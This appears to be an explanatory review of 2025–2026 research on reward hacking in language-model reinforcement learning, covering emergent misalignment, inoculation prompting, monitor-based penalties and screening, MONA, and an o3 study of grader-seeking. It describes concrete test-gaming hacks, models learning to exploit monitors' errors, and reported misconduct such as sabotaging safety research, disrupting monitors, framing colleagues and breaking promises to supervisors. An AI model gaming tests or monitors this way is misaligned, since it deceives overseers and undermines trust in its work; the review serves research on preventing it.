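The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model in coding environments that the company uses in its own training. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and describe three ways a program could pass without solving the problem: exiting with a success code before the tests ran, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, or adding a configuration file that changed the reported result to a pass.

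The model had to know about these hacks to use them. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described them. In the other, the model trained on synthetic documents about them, such as news articles and blog posts, before reinforcement learning on the coding tasks.

The model learned to reward hack and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the coding tasks. The researchers' list of misbehaviours, quoted by CyberScoop, includes sabotaging safety research, disrupting monitors, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general misconduct. The synthetic documents alone had not raised the model's misalignment score, which suggests that the reward hacking caused the increase.

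Anthropic then applied ordinary safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer. According to Rogero, this removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only chats would have missed the problem. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a 2026 post by Yudelson and Ivanov, lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more diverse, and inoculation prompting, which permits the hack during training.

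Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway. When the models knew about the hacks from documents instead, the two Olmo models learned to hack but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

Misalignment was much less consistent than in Anthropic's study. After training on the documents, one run of the smallest Olmo model framed a colleague in 65 percent of trials, but misbehaved in no more than 5.5 percent on any of the other three tests reported. A second run of the same model framed a colleague in 39 percent. For two of the four models, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, so hacking cannot explain the whole increase.

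Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise three hacks, whereas a wider variety might teach it a general habit of cheating, with worse side effects. Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a diverse set of hackable environments. Both models learned to hack and kept hacking in new environments with a different structure, but neither became egregiously misaligned, so variety does not seem to be enough. Another suggestion is that open models associate hacking with wrongdoing less strongly than Claude does, so learning to hack changes their general behaviour less.

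### Telling the model that hacking is allowed

Inoculation prompting is based on a similar idea, that the effect of a rewarded hack depends on what the hack means in context. It works as follows:

1. The developer adds a line to the training prompt that permits or requests the hack.
2. The policy attempts the task, and hacks earn rewards as before.
3. The update makes hacking more likely after a prompt that contains the line.
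4. The developer removes the line when training is over.

If the prompt includes a line permitting reward hacks, a hack is an example of following instructions. Otherwise, rewarding the same code also rewards the model for acting against its developer's wishes, which may strengthen a general tendency to do so. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes adding the line as moving the triggers for harmful behaviour outside the ordinary range of prompts.

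If a prompt forbids a hack that still earns a reward, training rewards disobedience. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models under prompts that ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibition delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it.

Inoculation substantially reduced misalignment in Anthropic's study. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), inoculated models that hacked had misalignment scores very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. The paper also tested whether a model could get the same protection in advance from documents that portrayed reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this belief much more readily after training, even when challenged, but the belief did not protect it once it learned to hack. Permission to hack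 may need to be in the prompt when the hack earns its reward.

Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation on the smaller Olmo model. The model learned to hack with all six prompt wordings they tested, and learned soonest when the prompt asked it to hack. The highest rates of disrupting monitors and framing colleagues came from runs with inoculation prompts. This is the reverse of Anthropic's finding, though Golechha and colleagues regard their results as unclear.

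Inoculation can also leave the misconduct in place for prompts that resemble the training prompt. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues showed this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), mostly by training models to imitate examples, without reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography without naming him. The models later gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the training format. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in most models when later prompts omitted the instruction.

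When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate rose to almost 100 percent, well above the rate without inoculation. Some models also showed the behaviour when told "When roleplaying, be funny!", and even when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt worked better, with only very similar wording bringing the behaviour back, so the size of the gap depends on the inoculation prompt.

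Reinforcement learning may leave a smaller gap, because a model learns from its own attempts. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. When the model was given the exact prompt again, about 12 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 22 percent after training on another model's false answers. Prompts with similar or opposite meanings no longer had any effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

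A developer cannot reliably find the remaining triggers by reading prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity under different prompts with its activity under the inoculation prompt. Similarity in internal activity was a better predictor than similarity in wording of which prompts would bring the behaviour back. In a coding agent, an ordinary request to get the tests passing by any means might produce internal activity so similar to that of a prompt that once permitted hacking that the agent hacks again.

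### Penalties and screening on a small model

Anthropic's results concern general misconduct, but a developer also needs to know whether a model will still hack after training and whether it has learned the task. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper, compares remedies on Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

In the coding environment, the model writes solutions to LeetCode problems, and the environment checks them by calling `run_tests()`. A solution can replace this function by defining its own with the same name. Passing earns 3 points, and correctly formatted code earns 0.5. Before training, the model tried to replace the function in 0.09 percent of attempts. Without a remedy, the model discovered the hack within about 100 training steps in every run, and the trained models used it on 79 percent of test problems.

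Penalties subtract 3 points from each attempt the monitor flags, while screening leaves flagged attempts out of the training update. With a perfectly accurate monitor, penalties reduced hacking to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9 percent. Both methods also produced models that were better at programming than models trained in an environment without the loophole, so stopping the hack does not have to make a model worse at the task.

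Screening was less effective because it does not discourage any behaviour. Solutions that were correct but also replaced the test function kept their reward, so replacing it kept becoming more common. Screening also went wrong when a poor monitor discarded more than half of the attempts, because the hacks it missed then had a large influence on the update. With imperfect monitors, hacking rose above 20 percent in four screening runs but only one penalty run.

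When the monitor was wrong, penalties did more damage than screening, because penalising legitimate code discourages whatever that code did well. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening scored about 2.3 percentage points higher on programming than models trained with penalties. More accurate monitors led to better programming under both methods.

A penalty can also be too small. Suppose a monitor is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are random. An undetected hack earns 3.5 points and a detected one 0.5, so hacks earn on average

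0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

The monitor also flags a tenth of honest attempts. Correct ones therefore average 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.2, and wrong ones 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.2. If the policy solves a fraction *p* of the problems, honest attempts average

3.2*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 3*p*.

This is more than 0.8 only if the policy solves more than 20 percent of the problems. Below that rate, hacking earns more reward even though the monitor catches nine hacks in ten. One of the three penalty runs with such a monitor ended in hacking.

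Inoculation gave uneven protection against hacking. After the researchers removed the training prompt, some models rarely hacked and others almost always did. The wording that reduced hacking most also reduced programming performance most. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in another environment. Inoculation suppressed hacking sooner than penalties did, but penalties preserved performance better, as did removing examples of hacking from the data used before reinforcement learning. The evidence that inoculation protects against wider misconduct is therefore stronger than the evidence that it stops hacking.

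### Monitors under longer training

Three runs per remedy are too few when one run may end with no hacking and another with a great deal. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the coding experiment with ten runs per condition and twice as many training steps. Most runs with an ordinary monitor now ended in hacking, whether the monitor was a judge or a probe (a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity).

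The earlier probe, which had prevented hacking when used with penalties, was trained on examples of this particular hack, while the new one was trained on other data. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on the hack itself, it worked again. Like the Qwen team's monitor for bug fixes, this kind of probe works best on hacks that developers have already seen.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly reversing some correct verdicts. A simulated monitor that was right only 70 percent of the time did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random errors give the policy no pattern to learn, while a real monitor repeats the same kinds of mistake, which the policy can learn to exploit. Judges that were equally accurate at the start also produced different results. Models trained with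 GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 percent of test problems, compared with 12.7 percent with Qwen3 235B.

Harsher penalties helped up to a point. The harshest setting made hacking rarer, but 40 percent of runs under it ended with a policy that gave almost only wrong answers. These monitors read only the submitted answer. Penalising a model's written reasoning can make it less informative.

Training on easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. Every unmonitored run ended in hacking on the standard problems, which the untrained model solved about 20 percent of the time. On an easier set, which it solved 49 percent of the time, 60 percent of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and the hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

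Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with a stricter threshold and a better judge in two other environments. In a medical chat that partly rewarded agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis, the combination reduced this agreement by about 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without that flaw in the reward. In a biography task that rewarded invented facts, it reduced hacking by 86 points, compared with 9 for an improved probe. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully prevented hacking without some loss of performance.

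*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* uses a KL penalty instead of a monitor. It applies the penalty only to the model's predictions of the words in the prompt, leaving the model's answers free to change, and reports hacking rates below 3 percent on three tasks.

### Hacking that fades and returns

How often models can earn reward honestly also affects when hacking appears. In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The models could rewrite the test function, but the prompt did not suggest doing so.

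For about ten steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but the new tests still checked the answer, and the models' programs failed them. The models then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with statements that only printed something, and hacking soon dominated. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model. A developer who inspected the attempts at step 20 could have concluded that the hacking had stopped for good.

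Wu and Tang suspected that hacking returned because the models got too little reward from solving problems. When they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini never went back to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, did. They then limited how many correct solutions could count in each update. Lowering this limit from 50 to 10 brought the hacking back sooner in both models. This second test is stronger evidence for their explanation because it changed only how much reward the models could get from correct solutions.

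Their remedy adjusts the reward using the model's internal activity. They compared this activity on pairs of sentences, none about programming, that differed in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. The average difference gives a direction, and they score each attempt by how far the model's activity points in that direction. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's score exceeds the average for its group. When *z* is positive, one version subtracts 2*z* from the reward, and another multiplies the reward by 1 − 2σ(*z*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)).

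If a hack earns 3.5 points and has a *z* of 1, subtraction leaves it with 1.5, still more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. Multiplication turns the reward into about −1.6. This probably helps explain why multiplication worked much better.

| Remedy | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama: hacked | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
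| Removing the signal while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Subtraction | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplication | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Even the best version leaves a good deal of hacking. One weakness is that the score is relative to the group, so if every attempt in a group is a hack, those with below-average scores keep their full reward.

### Rewarding each step separately

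Some hacks take several steps, and a monitor may not recognise the early steps as part of a hack. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method for such cases, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which does not require anyone to detect the hack.

Suppose an agent first writes tests and then writes a program that must pass them. Its programs pass thorough tests 40 percent of the time and trivial tests every time. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the test-writing step for the final result, so writing trivial tests gets an average reward of 1, compared with 0.4 for thorough ones, and the agent learns to write trivial tests.

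Under MONA, later rewards do not affect earlier steps. An overseer rates the agent's tests by how useful they seem for the rest of the job, and that rating is the only reward for writing them. If thorough tests get 0.9 and trivial ones 0.1, the agent learns to write thorough tests, even though its programs will then fail them more often.

MONA's drawback is that the agent can no longer learn from results the overseer did not foresee. If a strange-looking test would catch a serious bug, an agent in ordinary training could discover the test's value by trial and error, but MONA would discourage the test for as long as the overseer rated it poorly. MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step, such as writing tests that merely look thorough.

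### Whether o3 came to favour its grader

A policy that stops hacking may have learned to do the task, or may have learned what the grader checks. These are hard to tell apart because both produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished them by changing what a model believed about its grader. They studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training.

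The researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents about what different parties preferred. One set might state that OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in code while the company's leadership wants double ones, and another set would state the reverse. They trained one copy of the model on each set, then measured

(share using single quotes when the grader prefers them) − (share using single quotes when leadership prefers them).

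A large positive gap means the code follows the grader. The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the copies had no examples of the behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought would look good.

They first tested the method on models trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four evaluations it failed to show that a model trained to please users favoured users over the grader.

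The growing preference for the grader, which Rogero cites, appeared whether the grader was paired with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed little. The preference clearly grew on two of the four main coding evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

In a harder test, which involved honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then complete a coding task that required the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

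| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was very honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test might have made it look better than the early checkpoint. Its behaviour also followed its beliefs about the grader in a second test, where it could falsify reports to regulators.

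These results support Gwern's view that reward can become a target for a trained network. They do not show whether such a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and they do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

Training a model to hack can strengthen its tendency to follow the grader's preferences. In GPT-OSS 120B, the average shift towards the grader's preferred code style rose from 33 percentage points in the ordinary model to 86 in a version that other researchers had trained to hack. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training may not remove the tendency, because a policy that correctly predicts the grader's preferences earns the full reward, which leaves training nothing to correct.
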